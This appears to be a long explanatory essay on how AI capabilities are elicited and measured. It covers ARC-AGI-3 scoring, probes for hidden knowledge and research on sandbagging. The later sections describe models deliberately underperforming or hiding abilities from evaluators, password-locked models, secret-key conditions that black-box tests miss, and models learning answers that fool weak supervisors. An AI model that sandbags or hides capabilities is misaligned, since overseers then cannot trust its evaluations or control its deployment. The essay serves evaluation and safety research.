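ARC-AGI-3 scores each level by dividing the number of actions a human needed by the number the system took and squaring the result, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. A system that finished every level but took a fifth more actions than the human would score 69%. A 30-point gap therefore does not mean that GPT-6.2 Astra failed 30% of the games in the standard setup. That setup may have made Astra less efficient as well as less successful.

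OpenAI and ARC Prize have disagreed about which setup is fair. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in the official setup, which at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every action. According to The Decoder, OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup as well as the model, while ARC Prize replied that a standard setup makes comparisons fair. ARC Prize now reports both scores. The standard score is useful for comparing models, but the higher score is better evidence of what a model can do. Astra's 70.3% is a correct lower bound on its best score, but it is almost 30 points below that score.

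### Old models in academic papers

Readers of academic papers face another gap, because the models in those papers are often out of date. *Frontier Lag*, an audit that Gringras and Salahshoor first published in May 2026, used a language model to find 18,574 papers that tested named models on applied tasks in fields such as medicine and law. For 12,668 of these papers, it used Epoch AI's capability index to compare the tested model with the best one publicly available at the time of the test. If a paper tested several models, the audit generally used the best of them.

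The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and this lag grew by about four points a year. Only 18.4% of the papers with full text available gave a test date, so most of the dates in the audit are estimates. Among 746 papers that gave a date, the median lag was 3.52 points. The estimated dates may exaggerate the lag, or researchers who report dates may choose better models.

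Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any tests, so they cannot say how much better the newer models would have done. They also measured differences between models, whereas an elicitation gap concerns a single model. Their findings on test settings are more relevant to elicitation. Among full-text papers on models that can reason before answering, only 21.2% said whether reasoning was switched on. Readers of the rest cannot tell whether a low score came from a model with reasoning, one of its main abilities, switched off.

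The audit also estimates that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested. If an old model without tools fails at diagnosis, readers may conclude that AI cannot diagnose illness, although the test does not show that even the old model cannot.

### Why a gap on one test cannot be added to another

A better setup that adds 30 points on ARC-AGI-3 won't necessarily add 30 points on another test, because each method of elicitation fixes particular causes of failure, and other tests may not have those causes. Preserved reasoning helps in a long game, but it can't help with a question that the model answers in a single step. The tenfold increase in budget that added 11.7 points on FrontierMath would probably have added very little on HealthBench.

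Some methods do not even carry over to similar tasks. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-designed scaffold, scored 97.1% on an ARC-AGI-3 game its designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Much of the skill in the first result came from the scaffold's designers.

The gains from different methods can also overlap on the same test. In ARC Prize's table, raising GPT-6 Astra's effort from low to maximum added 45.2 points in the standard setup, and using the adapter at low effort added 80.5 points. With the adapter in place, the same increase in effort added only 0.6 points, bringing the score to 98.6%.

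Multiplying the losses is also unreliable. In an illustration by Gringras and Salahshoor, nine weaknesses in testing each reduce a model's performance to a fraction of what it would otherwise be, and multiplying the fractions gives about 12% of what the best setup would achieve. Even if each weakness left 90%, the nine together would leave only 39%. They warn that multiplying treats the weaknesses as independent, when strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Four of their fractions also reflect a change of model as well as a change of settings, so the product is not an estimate of any real gap. An evaluator has to vary the setup on a particular test to find out how much that test leaves unmeasured.

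### How the floor falls behind

Even a valid lower bound becomes less informative if systems improve faster than the tests. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, describe this with a simple model. They put all dangerous abilities on one scale, from mild to severe, and write yₜ for the system's true level at time t. The evaluator's estimate, ŷ, is the highest level that any test detects. The sensitivity r(u) measures how well the tests cover level u. The chance that the estimate is no higher than some level y is

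P(ŷ ≤ y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to yₜ.

The estimate is this low only if every test between y and the true level fails to detect what the system can do, which is less likely the more sensitive those tests are. The model assumes that a system always fails tests above its true level, so the estimate can never be too high. This assumption excludes cases where a system passes such a test because of leaked answers or weak marking.

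Suppose evaluators designed most of their tests for earlier systems, so sensitivity is 1 up to level 10 and 0.1 above it. Suppose also the developer has promised extra safeguards for any system at level 12 or higher.

| True level | Average estimate | Average shortfall | Chance that the tests show level 12 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 12 | 9.4 | 2.6 | 0% |
| 15 | 10.5 | 4.5 | 26% |
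| 20 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 55% |

The system's true level rises by 10, but the average estimate rises by only 4.3. When the system is three levels past the developer's threshold, the tests miss this about three times in four.

Bova and colleagues recommend dividing investment between tests for severe dangers and tests for abilities close to those of the best current systems. They simplify by using a single scale, but a system might be dangerous at hacking and nearly useless for making weapons. An evaluator would need a separate estimate for each kind of danger, and any of these estimates could fall behind what systems can actually do.

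Keeping the testing budget fixed can have a similar effect. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually score higher at large budgets, solving harder tasks and doing so more reliably. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while the later ones generally kept improving as the budget grew. An evaluator who uses the same small budget every year may therefore underestimate each new model by more than the one before.

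### Is the gap shrinking?

Some researchers think developers already draw out most of what their models can do on the tasks they train for. Developers now do a great deal of reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding, where a program can check the result. This training rewards a model for doing as well as possible within its budget, so a clever prompt should add little. Models may fall further short of their ability on messier tasks that are hard to check, but we could set a rough limit on that ability by assuming they could do as well there as on the tasks they trained for. Spending far more on computing might show what ordinary models will do in six to twelve months, but few people would pay that much.

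Results on software tasks support this view. Going from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of coding scaffolds, notes that a deliberately minimal scaffold reached about 74% on SWE-bench Verified. It proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that each addition to a scaffold may help less than the one before. SWE-bench Verified is also poorly suited to measuring further gains, because many of its remaining tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions.

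Other researchers think years of outside effort would reveal much more. Developers replace their leading models within months, so nobody spends long getting the most out of any of them. By contrast, thousands of researchers spent years studying ResNet-50, an image-recognition model from 2015, and BERT, a language model from 2018. New methods may also bring out abilities that nobody can reach today, just as public models that reason at length appeared only in late 2024. On this view, today's models might be able to automate nearly all of current AI research if a strong team worked on them for four years, and nobody knows how to show that they couldn't.

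This last argument shows that there is no known ceiling, but not that the gap is large. A better test would be to apply today's elicitation methods to the best models from a year or 18 months ago and see whether they can reach the level of today's models. If they can't, most of the recent progress came from better models rather than better elicitation.

The ARC-AGI-3 results are evidence against the view that the gap between measured and actual ability is now small everywhere. One hypothesis in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* is that the choice of scaffold matters less for more capable models, yet on ARC-AGI-3 that choice changed GPT-6.2 Astra's score by almost 30 points. The gain required only a feature of OpenAI's own service, not years of research. But if OpenAI trained the model with that feature, the result also fits the view that developers already get most of the available performance in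 their own setups, and that outsiders miss it by using different ones.

Part of the disagreement is about whether further training counts as elicitation. If any amount of training counts, the gap between a model's measured ability and what it can do includes everything anyone could teach it, so the gap must be very large. If only prompts, scaffolds and budgets count, the evidence suggests that the gap is already small for some software tasks, but the evidence for a small gap is much weaker in mathematics and hacking.

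### When elicitation could support a ceiling

A developer may not need to know what a model could do after four years of effort. In *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, examines when testing could show that a model will not exceed some level of danger in a particular setting. Redwood assumes that the model and its surroundings stay fixed, and considers two ways the model could do better in use than in the test.

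Users might get more out of the model than the testers did. To rule this out, the testers need at least as much labour and skill as the users they stand in for. Redwood gives the example of a hundred full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists a developer has to worry about. Both groups can read the same published research. But no team can stand in for the whole research community over many years. If the weights are secure, the developer can repeat the test as methods improve and respond to what it finds, but it can't withdraw the model after releasing the weights.

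The other possibility is that something in real use brings out an ability that the test did not. If the developer relies on prompting a version without refusals, it has to list the habits that could make the model underperform, such as still avoiding harmful tasks or imitating what a typical person would write instead of performing as well as it can. It then has to argue that training removed most of these habits and that the rest are unlikely.

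If the developer fine-tunes the model on some tasks and measures it on others, Redwood's argument for a ceiling has three conditions:

1. Any habit that lowers performance on the test tasks also appears in the training tasks.
2. The training penalises that habit.
3. The training removes what it penalises.

The first condition can fail because the developer has too few tasks. If it has only ten and uses five for training, a habit that affects one kind of task may appear only in the other five.

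The second can fail because it relies on people to provide examples or mark the model's work. A model may do best with methods that no person would use. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents ran the scoring program about eight times as often as human experts did. Training such an agent to copy the experts could make it worse. People may also fail to recognise good work when a model is better at the task than they are.

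The third can fail if producing enough good examples is too expensive. It can also fail for skills that a model picks up while working. For instance, a future model might learn over a month on the job, even though its developers had no practical way to train it on tasks that long.

Redwood suggests checking whether an elicitation method can restore the known performance of models that researchers have deliberately made to underperform. Passing this test shows that the method can recover abilities someone has already observed, but it is weaker evidence about abilities nobody has yet brought out. Redwood also notes that a developer can leave a safety margin for imprecise elicitation. Most outside evaluators could not make the argument from fine-tuning.

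## Knowledge inside the model that its answers do not show

Better prompts and larger budgets can reveal only what eventually appears in a model's output. A model may also have hidden knowledge, which is information that someone can read from its internal states but that does not appear in its output. Looking for it requires access to those states, which only the developer has for most leading models.

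### How a probe reads a model

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that predicts one piece of information from a hidden state. Most probes are linear, which means they multiply each number by a weight, add up the results and convert the total into a probability. Researchers fit the probe's weights to labelled examples and then test it on new ones, without changing the model itself.

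Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used a probe to test whether models know more facts than they express. They pair each right answer to a question with each plausible wrong one, and define knowledge relative to a method of scoring answers:

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

External scoring methods use only the probabilities a model assigns to its output, while internal methods can also use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal method gives a clearly higher average K than every external method.

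One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The example for Google's Gemma 2 model lists two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

| Scoring method | Top answer | K |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | BMW | 3/8 |
| The same, adjusted for length | BMW | 2/8 |
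| Probability of calling the answer correct when asked | BMW Group and Volvo Buses (tied) | 5/8 |
| Probe | Volvo Buses | 8/8 |

The full study covered Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2, three open-weight models with seven to nine billion parameters. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers from each model to each of about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. Another model marked the answers. If the reference answer was not among the samples, the researchers added it to the list.

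The probe beat every external method for all three models on all four kinds of question. Its average K was 40% higher than the best external method's. The gap was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama, which was better at judging answers when asked.

In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The share was 7.2% when counting only cases where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 1%. Luck probably explains little of this, because the probe ranked more than 200 different answers on average for questions about spouses.

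### Could the probe have learned the answers itself?

A probe is trained on labels, so it may learn a skill that the model lacks. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check for this. They trained probes to read parts of speech from an older language model, ELMo. For comparison, they gave every word a random tag and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those tags. Because the tags were random, a probe could learn them only by memorising each word's tag.

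A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones. A more complex probe, a small neural network, got 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores its selectivity. The complex probe's selectivity was 4.5 points, against 26 for the linear one, so its high accuracy on the real tags is much weaker evidence about what ELMo represents.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, still presents this comparison as the baseline for judging probes. Researchers also adapt it to rule out particular shortcuts. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning can turn a wrong direct answer into a correct one. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just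 by recognising a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 of their main probes beat this control.

The probe's training labels are less of a concern for obscure facts, because nobody could work out who makes the Volvo B58 from the answers to 2,000 other questions. Gekhman and colleagues removed overlaps between the training and test facts. They also trained the probe on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, mostly using questions the model could answer, so that the probe could not succeed merely by detecting whether the topic was familiar.

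The probe's training set still leaves some doubt about what it learned. The right answers were the model's first choices, while the wrong ones came from a setting that makes unusual output more likely. The probe may therefore have learned partly to give higher scores to likely or well-formed answers. A bias toward likely answers would have lowered the scores of answers the model never produced, but a bias toward well-formed ones could have raised them.

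A probe may also detect a strong association rather than the truth. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that associates Barack Obama with Chicago, which can lead it to say correctly that he studied there and wrongly that he was born there. When Llama 3 made errors of this kind, standard detection methods scored 0.48 to 0.69 at telling them from correct answers, where guessing scores 0.5. For errors without a strong association, the scores were 0.86 to 0.93.

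The two studies do not contradict each other, because Cheang and colleagues compared answers to different questions, whereas K is calculated by comparing answers to the same question. But a probe's reading is less trustworthy when a wrong answer is closely associated with the subject.

### Poorly calibrated, concealed and absent knowledge

Some knowledge that seems hidden is already present in a model's output probabilities. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, followed from their premises. The model answered "yes" every time, so it was right half the time. But a probe ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time.

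The researchers then measured how strongly the model favoured "yes" over "no" in each case. This margin was always positive, but it was larger for a valid conclusion than for an invalid one 89% of the time. The model failed mostly because its threshold for saying "yes" was too low. Raising the threshold by one fixed amount, chosen using other logical structures, increased accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, and letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90%.

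Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases in which a model's answers are no better than chance:

| Case | Output probabilities | Probe | What could recover the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly calibrated | Informative | Informative | A new threshold or a better prompt |
| Concealed | Near chance | Informative | Access to internal states |
| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | Neither |

"Concealed" does not imply intent here. (Deliberate underperformance is the subject of the next section.)

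The probe outscored the margin by 0.076 on the smallest model and by only 0.008 on one with eight billion parameters. As an example of knowledge the model lacked, the researchers asked the smallest model where an ant would end up after four to six moves on a grid. The margin scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58.

They also checked whether the logic probe was responding to the logic. A probe still scored 0.82 without the premises, so much of the signal came from how plausible the conclusion sounded. When the invalid conclusions used the same words as the valid ones with the roles swapped, a probe scored only 0.59 without the premises and 0.92 with them.

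In another test, models wrote their own conclusions. Ten simple features of the visible text, such as length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did, so an evaluator would have gained nothing from internal access in that test.

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. That fits their logic tasks, but a bad threshold cannot explain the 40% gap in *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on how answers rank. One of the external methods in that study also already used the model's probability of calling an answer correct. Recalling obscure facts may differ from checking logic in this respect.

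### Reaching the same knowledge through prompts and reasoning

A different prompt may also bring out hidden knowledge. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia without looking inside the models. They counted a fact as stored if a model could usually supply it when given the passage leading up to it. To count as knowing the fact, the model also had to answer differently worded questions about it in both directions, such as where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

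GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of all the facts without reasoning and 11% to 12% with it. With reasoning, models trained to reason recalled 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two reasons why reasoning helps with such simple questions. First, writing more tokens gives the model more computation. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on one set of questions was 55.4%, compared with 45.7% without reasoning. Second, recalling related facts makes the right answer easier to recall, although inventing false facts makes a wrong answer more likely.

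That set had the same four kinds of question as *Inside-Out*, but the models were different. Reasoning might therefore recover some of the answers that never appeared in 1,000 attempts, but the study does not show how many.

*Structured but Silent* (2026) calls generation a "lossy channel" for information in hidden states. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos tried to separate that information from what the model says. They gave seven models mathematics problems, many of them unsolvable because information was missing or contradictory. One probe predicted whether a problem was solvable, and another predicted whether the model would treat it as solvable.

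The first probe scored 0.66 to 0.87 and the second 0.83 to 0.94, and they relied on different directions in the hidden states. Warning the model in the prompt that problems might be unsolvable mainly affected the second probe. For Gemma 4, the mildest warning changed the second probe's verdict alone in 35% of cases and the first probe's alone in 7%. This suggests that the warning mostly changed what the model said. The evidence about knowledge is less direct, because the first probe's labels recorded whether a problem was solvable, not whether the model had recognised this.

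### Does readable knowledge count as an ability?

Whether a system can do something may depend on what we count as part of it. The accuracy figures in *Inside-Out*, averaged over the three models, show how much difference this makes.

| What counts as the system | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model, taking the likeliest token at each step | 21.2% |
| The model with 1,000 attempts, choosing by its own probabilities | 22.3% |
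| The model with 1,000 attempts and a probe to choose among them | 23.7% |
| The same, after someone adds any missing right answer to the list | 32.0% |
| The model with 1,000 attempts and a chooser who knows the answer | 44.3% |

A developer could build the system in the third row, so its 23.7% counts towards the best result the developer could attain. An evaluator who sees only text could not build it. The 32.0% is not a lower bound on the ability to answer these questions, because someone has to supply answers the model never produced. It does show some ability to pick the right answer from a list, which could matter to a user who has already narrowed a problem to a few possibilities. In the last row, the chooser supplies much of the knowledge.

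A probe, like a scaffold, is part of the method used to get a result from a model, so a claim about capability should say whether it includes one. The more a probe learns from its own labels, the less of the result can be attributed to the model. Something must also turn the probe's reading into an answer or an action before it counts as success at the task. But a model might use information it cannot report, for example when choosing between plans, so its failure to state a fact does not prove that the fact has no effect on its behaviour.

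### Holding the weights and knowing what they contain

The theory of usable information, from Xu and colleagues, makes it possible to say how much an observer can get from a hidden state. Let Y be the fact, X the data and V the set of predictors the observer can use. Write H(Y | X) for the lowest average surprise that any predictor in V can achieve after seeing X, where surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true value. H(Y) is the same quantity without X. The usable information is

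I(X → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

If V contains every possible predictor, this equals ordinary mutual information. For a certain family of linear predictors, it equals the amount of variation explained, rather than the fraction.

Suppose a hidden state contains two independent numbers, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and a probe must predict whether they match. A linear probe that sees both numbers minimizes its average surprise by always giving a probability of 50%, so it gets zero bits. A probe that can multiply them gets the full bit, because the product is +1 exactly when they match. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a representation can contain a lot of information in total but little that a given observer can use.

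The distinction also explains why hidden states are worth reading. A model computes them from the prompt. This computation adds no information in the ordinary sense, but it can make the information in the prompt easier to use, as decrypting a message does. In the logic study by Villuri and colleagues, linear probes scored at most 0.60 on the first few layers and about 0.95 from the sixteenth layer onwards.

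A model's weights similarly determine how likely it is to give each answer to every prompt, so a developer who holds them already has, in the ordinary sense, complete information about how the model will respond. In practice, the developer has to find the right prompt, run the model or train a suitable probe, and can do this for only a tiny fraction of possible cases. Staff may not think to look for a particular ability, or may have no labelled examples with which to train a probe.

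"Everything the developer knows" can therefore mean everything that follows from its files, or everything its staff can work out with the time and computing power they have. The second meaning is the relevant one when deciding whether to release a model. In that sense, a developer can hold the weights for years and still learn something about its own model from an outsider's test.

### Eliciting knowledge that nobody can check

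Training a model to report what it knows is hardest when the developer cannot check the answers. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study this problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a fact latent if the developer cannot observe it directly. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is what the system considers most likely. They model training as feedback from a grader who rewards answers that match the grader's own best guess.

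Suppose an engineer trains a system to classify code as correct or incorrect, and labels every training example accurately. A system that gives its own best guess could get a perfect score, and so could one that predicts what the engineer would say. Their answers would differ only later, on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. The first system would flag the bug, while the second would label the code correct.

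Friedl and colleagues prove three main results, which in simplified form are:

1. If a system has enough information to identify the right answer and is capable enough, its honest answers are also truthful.
2. If the grader makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every fully capable system will give the grader's answers instead of honest ones.
3. If the grader makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a system that predicts the grader. This holds for any training method that is indifferent between systems that perform optimally in training.

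The third result follows because feedback that depends only on behaviour cannot distinguish two systems that behave identically throughout training. Although the title uses the word "impossibility", the result shows only that honesty is not guaranteed, and it does not establish how likely a dishonest system is. Real training methods may favour one kind of system over the other, but the theorem gives no reason to expect them to favour the honest one.

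The proofs also assume that the system and the developer divide the world into the same variables, that the system makes no mistakes about what it observes, and that every question asks for the value of one variable. The first two results further assume that an answer affects only the reward, and they hold for almost all such situations. Without shared variables, the problem would probably be harder, since a question might refer to something that has no counterpart in the system's model of the world.

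Friedl and colleagues suggest training with feedback from methods that examine a model's internals, which the theorem would not cover. But probes face a similar difficulty. If people label all the training examples correctly, a probe that tracks the truth and one that tracks what people would believe fit the labels equally well. Telling the two probes apart requires a case where people would be wrong and someone knows the right answer. An outside evaluator with a secret answer key or specialist knowledge may be able to supply such a case.

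## Models that underperform on purpose, and what behaviour can prove

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation, either by the model itself or because its developer arranged it. Suppose a system that could solve 80% of a set of tasks solves only 50% because it is sandbagging. If the score is sound, it is still a valid lower bound, but it is 30 points below what the system can do. Weak elicitation also leaves a gap, but more effort will usually close some of it, whereas a sandbagging system may keep holding back however hard the evaluator tries.

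### Why a system might aim for a low score

Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, describes the incentive with a small mathematical model. (Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to set rules for people or systems that know things the rule-maker does not.) A system has capability η and chooses a performance a between 0 and η. Performing below its capability costs it ½(η − a)². It values later deployment at B, multiplied by a discount factor δ because deployment comes later. With probability ω the evaluator's score affects the decision to deploy, and each unit of score then lowers the chance of deployment by ν. The system's best choice is

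a* = η − δBων, or zero if this is negative.

At that point, lowering its performance slightly further would cost the system exactly as much as it gained in expected deployment.

Suppose the capability is 0.8, δB is 1 and ν is 0.4. The system scores 0.8 if its score never affects deployment, 0.6 if it does so half the time, and 0.4 if it always does. All three scores are valid lower bounds, but the bound is least informative when the evaluation has the most influence on deployment. Someone who knew the incentives could add the shortfall back to the score, since it is the same for every system that scores above zero. In practice, nobody knows how much a model "values" deployment, or whether its behaviour is consistent enough for the formula to apply.

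Tian builds on *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), which assumes that a system can hide capabilities but cannot fake them. In Tian's version, performance can never exceed capability. This assumption excludes all the ways a score can be too high, including leaked answers, weak marking, cheating, help from people and luck. An evaluator therefore has to rule those out separately before treating the score as a lower bound. Tian also assumes that high scores lead to restrictions, but many tests reward high scores, which creates an incentive to inflate them.

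Bergemann and colleagues ask how deployment rules should account for sandbagging. Suppose a system with capability 0.9 would receive tighter limits than one with capability 0.7. The more capable system can underperform to get the looser limits, but the less capable one cannot score 0.9. Systems will therefore reveal their capability only if a higher score never brings tighter limits. This is no problem if more capable systems have aims closer to ours, because they should have looser limits anyway. If their aims are further from ours, using the evaluation to set limits does no better in this model than giving every system the same limit. The model is deliberately simple, but it points to a difficulty for safety policies that place more restrictions on more capable systems.

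### Telling inputs apart

Mahran considers what an evaluator could establish about a system that might be holding back. The theory sorts inputs into groups whose members an agent cannot tell apart, so the agent has to respond in the same way to every input in a group. This grouping is the agent's "partition".

This example is a smaller version of one of Mahran's. A problem has four worked solutions, each with valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer of 3 or 8. The evaluator reads only the final answer, so it can distinguish only two groups of solutions. It sends each solution to a system and accepts any reply with the same final answer as the solution it sent.

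| System | What it can tell apart | Reply to valid 3 | Reply to flawed 3 | Reply to valid 8 | Reply to flawed 8 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, but holding back | All four solutions | valid 3 | valid 3 | valid 8 | valid 8 | Passes |
| Equal to the evaluator | Final answers only | valid 3 | valid 3 | valid 8 | valid 8 | Passes |
| Reads every 8 as a 3 | Reasoning only | valid 3 | flawed 3 | valid 3 | flawed 3 | Fails on both 8s |

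The sharp system sees whether the reasoning is valid but replies as if it did not. Mahran proves that any system that draws every distinction its evaluator draws can do this, because it can work out which group the evaluator sees and reply as a weaker system would. A system that misses one of those distinctions has to give the same reply to two items that need different replies, so it fails at least one of them if the evaluator tests both. If it guesses at random instead, it has at most a one-in-four chance of passing both, and at most a one-in-64 chance of passing every time if the evaluator repeats the pair three times.

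Passing therefore shows that a system can distinguish at least as much as its evaluator can, and possibly much more. Failing is poor evidence of sandbagging, because an evaluator who treated it as a sign of concealment would accuse the third system, which is doing its best, and clear the first, which is holding back.

A better evaluator helps, but it can't always detect deliberate underperformance. Suppose a new evaluator reads the reasoning as well as the answer. If the sharp system cooperates, it passes, which establishes a higher floor. If it keeps replying as before, it fails on the flawed solutions exactly as the honest system in the second row does. Mahran proves that no test of behaviour can distinguish a weaker system from an exact imitation of it. An evaluator can detect an inexact imitation, but only on an input where it can see the difference.

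These theorems are about telling inputs apart, which is necessary for competence but not sufficient. A program that copies its input would pass the test above without being able to solve anything. The theorems also show only that a suitable set of replies exists. A real system would have to know how the weaker system behaves and be able to compute suitable replies, and Mahran's theory does not cover how hard that is.

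### Behaviour that depends on a rare condition

An evaluator may also miss an ability because the system shows it only under unusual conditions. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies evaluators who can see only a system's outputs. Suppose one test prompt in a thousand has an unusual feature that changes how the system behaves. An evaluator who draws prompts at random will need 1,000 on average to find one with that feature. A 95% chance of finding one takes 2,996 prompts, and a 99% chance takes 4,606.

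With only 100 prompts, there is a 90% chance of missing the feature altogether. Suppose half of all requests in real use have it, and the system does harm every time. The true rate of harm is then 50%, but the test results will usually look the same as those of a system that never does harm. Srivastava proves that, for at least one of these two systems, any estimate of the harm rate will be wrong on average by at least

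(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

Here δ (not Tian's discount factor) is how often the feature occurs in use, ε is how often it occurs in testing, L is the difference it makes to the rate of harm, and m is the number of prompts. In this case, the error is at least 11 percentage points.

If the condition is effectively random, 100 prompts have at most a 10% chance of meeting it, however carefully the evaluator chooses them. Srivastava also describes a condition that someone with a secret key can meet on every request, while an evaluator without the key has almost no chance of meeting it. The proof that this works relies on standard but unproven assumptions in cryptography. All these results concern the worst systems one could construct, and do not show that ordinary training produces anything like them.

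If a rare condition unlocks an ability, the measured score leaves out that ability but is still a lower bound. If the condition instead makes the system fail, the score is a lower bound only for requests without the condition. For example, a system that scored 80% in testing would score about 40% in use if half the requests triggered the failure.

### What prompting, noise and training recover

To study sandbagging, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know. They can create a password-locked model by training it to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. Its answers when given the password prove that it still has the ability.

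Mahran summarises several such experiments. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning a locked model on a few good demonstrations often recovered its full ability. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared methods. On multiple-choice questions, prompting was enough to recover the ability of both password-locked models and models treated with "circuit breaking", which disrupts the internal states a model uses for an unwanted task. On code-writing tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model.

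Tice and colleagues added random noise to models' weights. Noise normally makes a model worse, but when a model was instructed to underperform, some amount of noise raised its score in all 17 combinations of model and test. Noise also raised the scores of two password-locked models, though it made no appreciable difference once they had the password. This is probably because noise disrupts the underperformance before it destroys the ability. Tice and colleagues warn that the effect may be weaker on harder tests, where the ability itself may be fragile.

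These methods can succeed where, under Mahran's theorem, behaviour alone cannot, because the theorem applies to a fixed model, and fine-tuning or noise changes the model. But all these researchers knew which models were holding back, and an evaluator usually does not.

### Trying to catch sandbagging without knowing the answer

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a more realistic test, run at the UK's AI Security Institute with partners at FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless they received a password. A second team had to work out which ones. It had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine internal states, and then another 80 in which it could also train the models. The table shows the probability the second team gave that each model was sandbagging.

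| Model | What it was | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, with odd habits of speech | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest; a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The testers classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. The rules required high or low probabilities to win, so the testers probably exaggerated their confidence. With Yew, they made the mistake Mahran describes. They expected more from a model of its apparent size, so its honest failures looked suspicious. They found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts, because Cedar closely imitated a real weaker model. Prompting also misled them, because even irrelevant prompts sometimes raised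 honest models' scores.

Training was much more effective at recovering ability. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of a task restored both sandbagging models to at least their full performance. The testers ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking tasks, but Taylor and colleagues later found that it would have worked. Neither training on other tasks nor training against refusals reliably helped.

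A rise in score after training does not prove that a model was sandbagging. Baobab, an honest model, gained 10 points on a set of science questions. The size of the rise also does not show how much a model was hiding. Oak gained about 35 points on the hacking tasks after training, while the password raised its score by only 13, so most of the gain must have come from something other than removing the lock. An evaluator who only wants to raise the lower bound can still use the new score, provided that the claim is about what the model can do after such training.

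Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on examples of the tasks being tested, to remove any sandbagging. They caution that models someone locked on purpose may be easier to unlock than models that learn to sandbag by themselves. Their two games involved only ten models and one team of testers, which is too few to estimate how often such methods work.

### When the trainers are weaker than the model

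A single correct demonstration is easy to supply for a quiz but may be hard to find for a task the model does better than any person. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb* describes how Ryd and colleagues studied this problem. They trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to give plausible wrong answers when told to, then tried to recover its ability using much weaker models as supervisors.

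| Method | Share of full performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a weak model's answers | 85% to 94% |
| Fine-tuning on a very weak model's answers, in mathematics | 40% |
| Fine-tuning on ten verified answers | 83% to 99% |
| Fine-tuning on a weak or very weak model's answers, then reinforcement learning | 88% to 99% |

Reinforcement learning alone nearly always failed. The model either learned to give wrong answers that the supervisor accepted, or never tried a correct answer that training could reward. Fine-tuning the model first got it to try correct answers, which reinforcement learning could then reward.

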